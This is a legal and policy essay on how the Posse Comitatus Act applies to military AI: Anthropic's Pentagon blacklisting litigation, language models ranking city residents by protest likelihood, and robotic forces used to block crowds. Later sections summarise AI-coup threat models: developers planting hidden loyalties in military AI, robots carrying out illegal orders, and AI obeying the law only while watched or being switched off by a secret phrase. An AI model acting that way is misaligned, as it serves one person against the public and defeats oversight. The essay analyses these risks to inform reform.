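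Outsiders can compare very little of the contracts' wording. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing. They cover the prototype deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Only one document, OpenAI's, concerns work on classified networks.

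Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another, because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on August 27, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had punished the company for criticizing it. Her evidence included an email about the contract talks that an under secretary sent Amodei the morning after the formal designation, which said "we are very close here".

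The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected on November 20 that the court would agree. The department has not waited to move its classified AI work to other suppliers, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete.

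Neither case depended on whether the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support would be legal. But the appeals ruling matters for OpenAI's safeguards, because a filter that stops an operation the department considers lawful seems much like the danger that the majority accepted as a reason to exclude a supplier. If the ruling stands, a company that used its strongest protection against domestic surveillance might risk exclusion too.

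### A software search of a whole state

The contracts leave open whether analyzing data about Americans can amount to executing the laws. The closest precedent is *United States v. Dreyer*. In 2011 Steve Logan, a Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent in Georgia, used a program called RoundUp to search a public file-sharing network. He looked for any computer in Washington State offering files that matched known child pornography.

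The program found one. Logan downloaded two images and a video from it, and the FBI subpoenaed the internet provider for the customer's name. The customer was Michael Dreyer of Algona. Logan checked a Defense Department database and found that Dreyer had no current military connection. The Navy agency passed the case to the Algona police, who obtained a warrant and searched Dreyer's home. Dreyer received an 18-year sentence.

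In 2014 three judges of the Ninth Circuit ruled that Logan had broken the limits on military help to the police, and that the trial court should have excluded the evidence to deter the Navy from doing it again. A larger panel reheard the case in 2015 and rejected the government's arguments that the search served a military purpose and that the rules did not bind the agency's civilian agents. Washington state has large naval bases, but Logan had not tried to limit the search to people connected with them.

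The larger panel nevertheless let the prosecution keep the evidence from the Navy's unlawful search of an entire state. It blamed the violation on confusion within the institution about what the rules required. It thought the government should have a chance to correct itself, which it had begun to do, and so relied on the Navy to follow the rules in future instead of excluding the evidence.

Logan never touched anyone or entered a building, and the users had made the files available to strangers, but the court still treated the search as direct participation in law enforcement. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's 1991 opinion that only searches involving physical contact count. Using a language model instead of RoundUp would have made little difference. However, the precedent binds only courts in the western states, and it concerns an agent looking for a crime.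 Using a model to search for opinions is more alarming, but it is also further from the law enforcement activity that the Act restricts.

### The people in the Army's files

The Army has monitored Americans' political opinions before. During the Vietnam War, Just Security notes, its domestic intelligence program used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights, antiwar and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Much of the material came from newspapers and public meetings, and some went into a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland. The Army justified the program by saying that a president might send it into a city during a riot, as happened in Detroit in 1967, and that it needed to know what to expect.

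Some of the people the Army watched sued, arguing that the surveillance program's mere existence discouraged them from speaking and organizing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough and that they needed to show a specific present harm or the threat of one. Justice William Rehnquist, who had defended the program before the Senate as a Justice Department lawyer, voted with the majority.

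The Court did not declare the surveillance lawful, and Burger wrote that judges could still hear claims from people actually injured by unlawful military activity. That is little help to most people in a database, because they do not know they are in it and have suffered no visible harm.

### One ranking, two uses

Suppose an Army command buys location records, browsing histories and social media posts covering a large city, and has a language model rank the residents by how likely they are to join a protest. Older software mostly matched records that shared a name or a phone number. A language model can read the posts, infer political views the writer never stated, and sometimes link an anonymous account to a real person. Just Security gives nearly the same example, in which an analyst asks which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest against ICE.

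At first the command keeps the ranking in an intelligence file, to plan for a possible deployment. The Act probably does not apply. The command has not ordered anyone to do anything, no police force is involved, and protesting is not a crime, so the Army is not executing any law. *Laird* would also make a lawsuit difficult.

Other laws apply to the file more directly. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorizes the records or they are for authorized law enforcement. The Army would have trouble relying on the law enforcement exception, because calling the file law enforcement would come close to admitting a violation of the Posse Comitatus Act. Courts have sometimes stretched the exception to cover intelligence work, however, so the Army may be able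 to use it by describing the file as intelligence.

Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies, generally requires them to have a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purpose. The administration has made that purpose easier to claim by designating foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organizations. These designations make it easier to investigate any American with even a thin connection to the groups.

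The Fourth Amendment ought to matter most, but its application to purchased data is unsettled. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's location history from a phone company. It extended that reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Agencies argue that both decisions apply to data a company is forced to hand over, not to data a broker sells. Laperruque wrote in March that no independent court had ruled on the purchases.

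If the command had used OpenAI's system, the contract might have restricted the command more than any of these laws would. Ranking named residents of an American city is plainly intentional, so the department could not rely on the loophole for incidental data. It would have to argue that sorting data it already owned was not "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring".

The police might want to use the ranking to decide whom to arrest. If the command only passes on information it had already learned for its own purposes, the statutes on sharing information with the police may protect it. If it runs the model again to find suspects for them, or adjusts the ranking to suit their case, it is doing what Logan did. The Act therefore starts to apply when the military begins searching on behalf of law enforcement, which may be well before the police approach a suspect. The government would argue that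 analysis is passive help, as when the Navy housed a prisoner in *Yunis*, and a court outside the western states could agree.

Handing the list to the police might also make it easier to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that only those whose misleading reports had gone to businesses could sue over them. By the same logic, a resident has a stronger argument for a real injury if the Army sent their name to the police than if the name stayed in a military database.

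Anyone the police arrested, though, would have stronger arguments than the Act. A high score for protesting is not probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, and arresting people for their views violates the First Amendment whether or not a soldier helped. The Act also would not apply if the police or ICE ran the same model on their own computers, so a president could get such a list without the military. ICE has already used a tool from the software company Palantir to link government and commercial records.

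### Rules and bills on purchased data

The executive branch's rules leave most of this to the agencies. A 2024 framework for commercial data calls for extra protection for "sensitive" datasets, but it lets each agency decide which datasets qualify and does not list location data as sensitive. On June 5, 2026, the administration rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. Just Security reported that a more detailed framework was due in September.

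Congress has come closer to restricting data purchases than to changing the Posse Comitatus Act. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. Similar legislation, including the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in the summer of 2026 and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A ban on the purchases would deny the Army the data it uses for its ranking, whether or not the work was classed as law enforcement.

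## Robotic forces and the seizure of power

A president who wants to use troops against the public has always needed troops who are willing to act. In 1808, according to the Congressional Research Service, Thomas Jefferson turned to the state militia to enforce an unpopular trade embargo in Vermont. The militiamen were reluctant to act against their neighbors, so Jefferson had to send regular soldiers. Nunn quotes a member of the Minnesota National Guard who was deployed to the 2020 protests: "Soldiers up and down the ranks are scared about hurting someone." Robots would not hesitate because they knew the people they were sent against or feared hurting them.

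### Taking power without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the ability to refuse orders is a crucial check on power, and that AI could remove it. Anyone staging a coup today must persuade soldiers to take part. Established democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines did the soldiers' work, one person could seize power without persuading anyone. That person would not need the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

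Forethought describes several ways to gain control of a robotic force. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the military later buys, or someone could hack the machines or secretly manufacture a private army. The Act adds little in those cases, because the plotters would already be committing far more serious crimes. It matters most when the machines openly answer to a lawful commander. In one of Forethought's examples, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists, as commander in chief, that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

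All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledged that both were far beyond what existed in April 2025. The legal problem would start earlier, because a unit that did a battalion's work with a dozen operators would already lack most of the people who might object.

Few writers on AI and power mention the Posse Comitatus Act. Forethought's text does not name it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation would weaken security forces' ability to refuse orders, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group with access to advanced AI could carry out a coup, but neither mentions the Act in those passages. An exception is the blog post *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, in which a former CIA lawyer imagines autonomous drones inside the United States attacking whatever the president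 has defined as an invasion. The lawyer thinks a president could avoid the Act by invoking the Insurrection Act, and could cite *Martin v. Mott*, an 1827 Supreme Court decision, to argue that no court may review the president's decision to invoke it.

### Liability for what a robot does

The offender under the Act is "whoever" uses the armed forces, and a robot cannot be that person. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the law places duties on persons, so saying that AI should follow it is currently as meaningless as saying that cows should. Liability stays with the official who gave the order or the officer who supplied the machines, as it did in 1879 with the two officers who had supplied soldiers to a deputy marshal.

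It is less clear whether a robot is "any part of" the Army. The nearest precedents come from the Wounded Knee prosecutions, in which defendants charged with obstructing officers argued that the officers' use of military help was illegal. The military had supplied the officers with armored personnel carriers, ammunition and advisers. In *United States v. Jaramillo* and *United States v. Banks*, both decided in 1974, the judges acquitted defendants of obstruction because the role of military personnel left doubt about whether the officers had acted lawfully.

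In *United States v. Red Feather* (1975), another judge excluded evidence about the equipment, reasoning that Congress in 1878 had worried about troops and never discussed supplies. He read the Act as forbidding active help, such as arrests, searches and the pursuit of escaped prisoners, but allowing passive help, such as delivering equipment, maintaining it and training civilians to use it.

A robot that detains people resembles both equipment and troops. The Army supplies it like a vehicle, but it then does work that the judge would have called active if a soldier had done it. People drove the armored carriers at Wounded Knee and made each decision to use force. If a robot chooses whom to stop, a court could reasonably treat it as a substitute for troops. There is also a serious argument against that reading. Judges often resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor,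 and section 275, the related limit on military help to the police, restricts direct participation in arrests by a "member" of the armed forces, which a robot is not.

The requirement that a violation be willful makes prosecution harder when a system goes beyond its orders. If an officer tells robots to guard a federal building and they begin detaining people two streets away, the officer has probably not committed a crime. That changes if the officer learns of the detentions and leaves the robots running, or sent them out knowing that they had done the same thing in tests. Avoiding the facts on purpose may not protect the officer, because courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

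A vague order is harder to deal with. A commander could tell the system to keep an area calm, and the system could detain people to achieve this without being told to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI. A court might therefore find that the result was unlawful but that nobody had the state of mind the Act requires.

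### Immunity and pardons

A president who clearly violated the Act might still escape prosecution. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Commanding the military is plainly an official act. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised the case of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that even if that president were immune, the team's members would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them a reason to obey that duty.

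The Posse Comitatus Act is most likely to deter the people who pass on and carry out a president's orders, and automation reduces their number. If a president could command the machines directly, the only person who "uses" them under the Act might be the president, whom prosecutors might be unable to charge.

A president can also pardon subordinates, because violating the Act is a federal crime. The pardon can come before any charges but not before the crime, so subordinates would have to trust the president's promise of one. With soldiers, the president might need to make that promise to hundreds of people, any of whom could report it, while a robotic force would need only a few cooperative officers. Pardons do not cover state crimes such as false imprisonment, although federal officers could raise the defense that freed the deputy marshal in *In re Neagle*. Federal charges would come mainly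 from the next administration, so someone who intends to stay in power has less reason to fear them.

### Two hundred robots under five arrangements

Suppose crowds gather at a state capitol to protest a president's attempt to stay in office, and two hundred ground robots block the surrounding streets and detain anyone who tries to pass. No court has ruled on how the Act applies to such a force, but under existing law the answer would depend heavily on who runs the robots.

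If an Army unit runs the robots, the Act very probably forbids the operation. Soldiers would be choosing which streets to block and supervising the detentions, so it would hardly matter whether the robots were part of the Army. Judge Breyer found in *Newsom v. Trump* that troops had exercised compulsory power through blockades, and this would be a blockade under military command. The state could seek an injunction, as California did. But Breyer's finding that troops pervaded the agencies' work would be harder to repeat, because it rested partly on the number of troops, and a few operators could do the work of hundreds.

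The president could instead have the Army lend the robots to the Department of Homeland Security. The Act does not cover the department's civilian agents, and *Red Feather* supports lending them equipment and even maintaining it. The case against the loan would be stronger if soldiers stayed to operate the robots, or if software on a military network decided whom to detain. Even then, the government could defend the loan. Nunn notes that Defense Department guidelines let troops operate equipment such as surveillance drones in support of the police. Lending may be the most useful option for someone trying to seize power, because it requires neither a governor's consent nor a proclamation that might alarm Congress.

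The Act's wording fits a contractor's robots less well than the military's own. It is unclear whether the Act covers even the armed forces' civilian employees, and a company's staff have weaker ties to the military. An Army officer who directed the company's robots street by street might still violate the Act, because the officer is part of the Army. If Homeland Security hired the company, the Act would not apply, and people who were detained might do better to sue the company for false imprisonment.

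The robots would also fall outside the Act if they served in Title 32 status under a governor's command. Nunn calls the need for a willing governor a trivial barrier because there are 53 state and territorial governors to ask. In June 2020, 11 of the 15 governors Trump asked sent troops to Washington. Governors might agree more readily to send robots, because they would not have to call hundreds of people away from their jobs. But if federal software controlled the robots, the governor's command might be only nominal, and opponents could argue that the robots were really in federal service. Sending them into a state that objected would raise a separate constitutional dispute.

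After an Insurrection Act proclamation, even the Army unit would be allowed to enforce the law. Section 253 lets a president use the militia, the armed forces or "any other means", which would cover robots even if a court decided that they were not part of the Army. The protesters would keep their constitutional rights, but they would mostly have to assert them by challenging each detention separately, after the robots had cleared the streets.

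### A rule to invoke, and force outside the military

A defender of the Act could answer that it is valuable mainly because it gives people a reason to refuse before anything reaches a court. An officer or engineer whose superiors ask for robots that can detain crowds can cite a criminal statute instead of a personal objection, and OpenAI's staff could cite a contract that names the Act. General Sherman's objection in Los Angeles changed the MacArthur Park operation but did not stop it. Building a robotic force would normally involve budgets, contracts and tests, which gives many people a chance to object before the robots can be used. Robots can also keep records. The troops in Los Angeles reported no violations, whereas a judge could review every detention in the logs of 200 robots, provided nobody deleted them.

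This check depends on people who will raise the Act and can keep their jobs afterward. Lawfare reports that Hegseth fired the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025, claiming they would be "roadblocks". It also reports that the head of U.S. Southern Command retired early after expressing reservations about strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. In Just Security's *Legal Foundations of Honorable Military Service*, former military lawyers write that senior officers increasingly face orders that challenge their oath to the Constitution.

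Another objection is that the Act focuses on the wrong institution. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that the military is no longer the only or even the main coercive threat to American democracy. Cyberattacks and disinformation can now coerce people without soldiers, and the government gives contractors and civilian agencies work that soldiers once did. Her most direct example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the office that Elon Musk led in early 2025. Its small team of computer experts took control of payroll, personnel and data systems across the government, and within weeks it had put thousands of federal employees on leave. The Act did not apply because no soldiers took part.

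Forethought describes a similar route to power, in which a head of state uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and selective lawsuits until nobody can effectively resist. But someone planning to seize power may still need force, because controlling a payroll does not clear a crowd from a capitol or physically remove officials who refuse to leave. Brooks is right that the force need not be military, since immigration agents with their own robots could supply it without violating the Act.

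### What reform would change

Nunn's 2024 proposal for the Brennan Center would most clearly affect robots under a governor's command, because it would extend the Act to Guard missions that the president requests under Title 32. For robots run by an Army unit, which the Act already covers, the proposal would let people harmed by a violation sue for damages and would require criminal courts to exclude the resulting evidence. The House included such an exclusion rule in its 2021 and 2022 defense bills, but negotiators removed it both times.

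The proposal might still let the armed forces lend robots to law enforcement. It would extend the Act to direct and indirect support for law enforcement, but it would still allow any support that Congress has authorized, and Congress has already authorized the armed forces to lend equipment. Closing that gap would probably require a provision that treats a machine that can detain people as part of the armed service that owns it, even while on loan. The proposal does not address contractors, so their robots would need a provision too.

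Nunn warns that none of these changes would work without an overhaul of the Insurrection Act, because a president could still use it to bypass the Posse Comitatus Act. The Brennan Center wants narrower grounds for invoking it and effective checks by Congress and the courts. These reforms would directly change only what happens after a proclamation, and the checks would have to work quickly, since the robots could clear the capitol before a judge had reviewed the case.

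In *Domestic Military Deployments After Trump*, Mirasola (2025) considers Congress the only branch able to repair this area of law and suggests restricting funding as well as presidential powers. A ban on funding robotic policing could cover all five arrangements if Congress wrote it broadly enough, because federal money would pay for the robots in each.

Another approach is to build the restraint into the machines. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly and require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders. The paper calls agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". It treats the restraint as especially important in government, where immunity often protects officials from punishment afterward. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they pass tests of whether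 they follow the law.

Robots that met this standard should refuse to block the streets for an Army unit, but they would refuse only what the law forbids. If the Army lent them to civilian agents, or the president had issued a proclamation, the Act would give them little or no reason to refuse. They could still refuse to carry out detentions that violated the Fourth Amendment.

Someone would also have to decide what the law means. Robots trained to accept the department's legal opinions would have accepted the "constitutional exception" for crowd control in Los Angeles. Forethought expects people would be reluctant to trust robots that judged the law for themselves. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether such a requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

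*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical reply to the proposal, questions whether training can make AI obey the law reliably. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves acknowledge that a system might obey only while people are watching, or that a secret phrase might turn off its limits. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

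Forethought suggests two rules that would require less legal judgment from the machines. The first, which it proposes tentatively, would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any insurrection. Robots could still detain people without shooting. The second would divide control of the machines, either by giving each officer only a small group or by requiring several people to approve a large operation. This could help even after an Insurrection Act proclamation, because it would bring back some of the people who can refuse an order.
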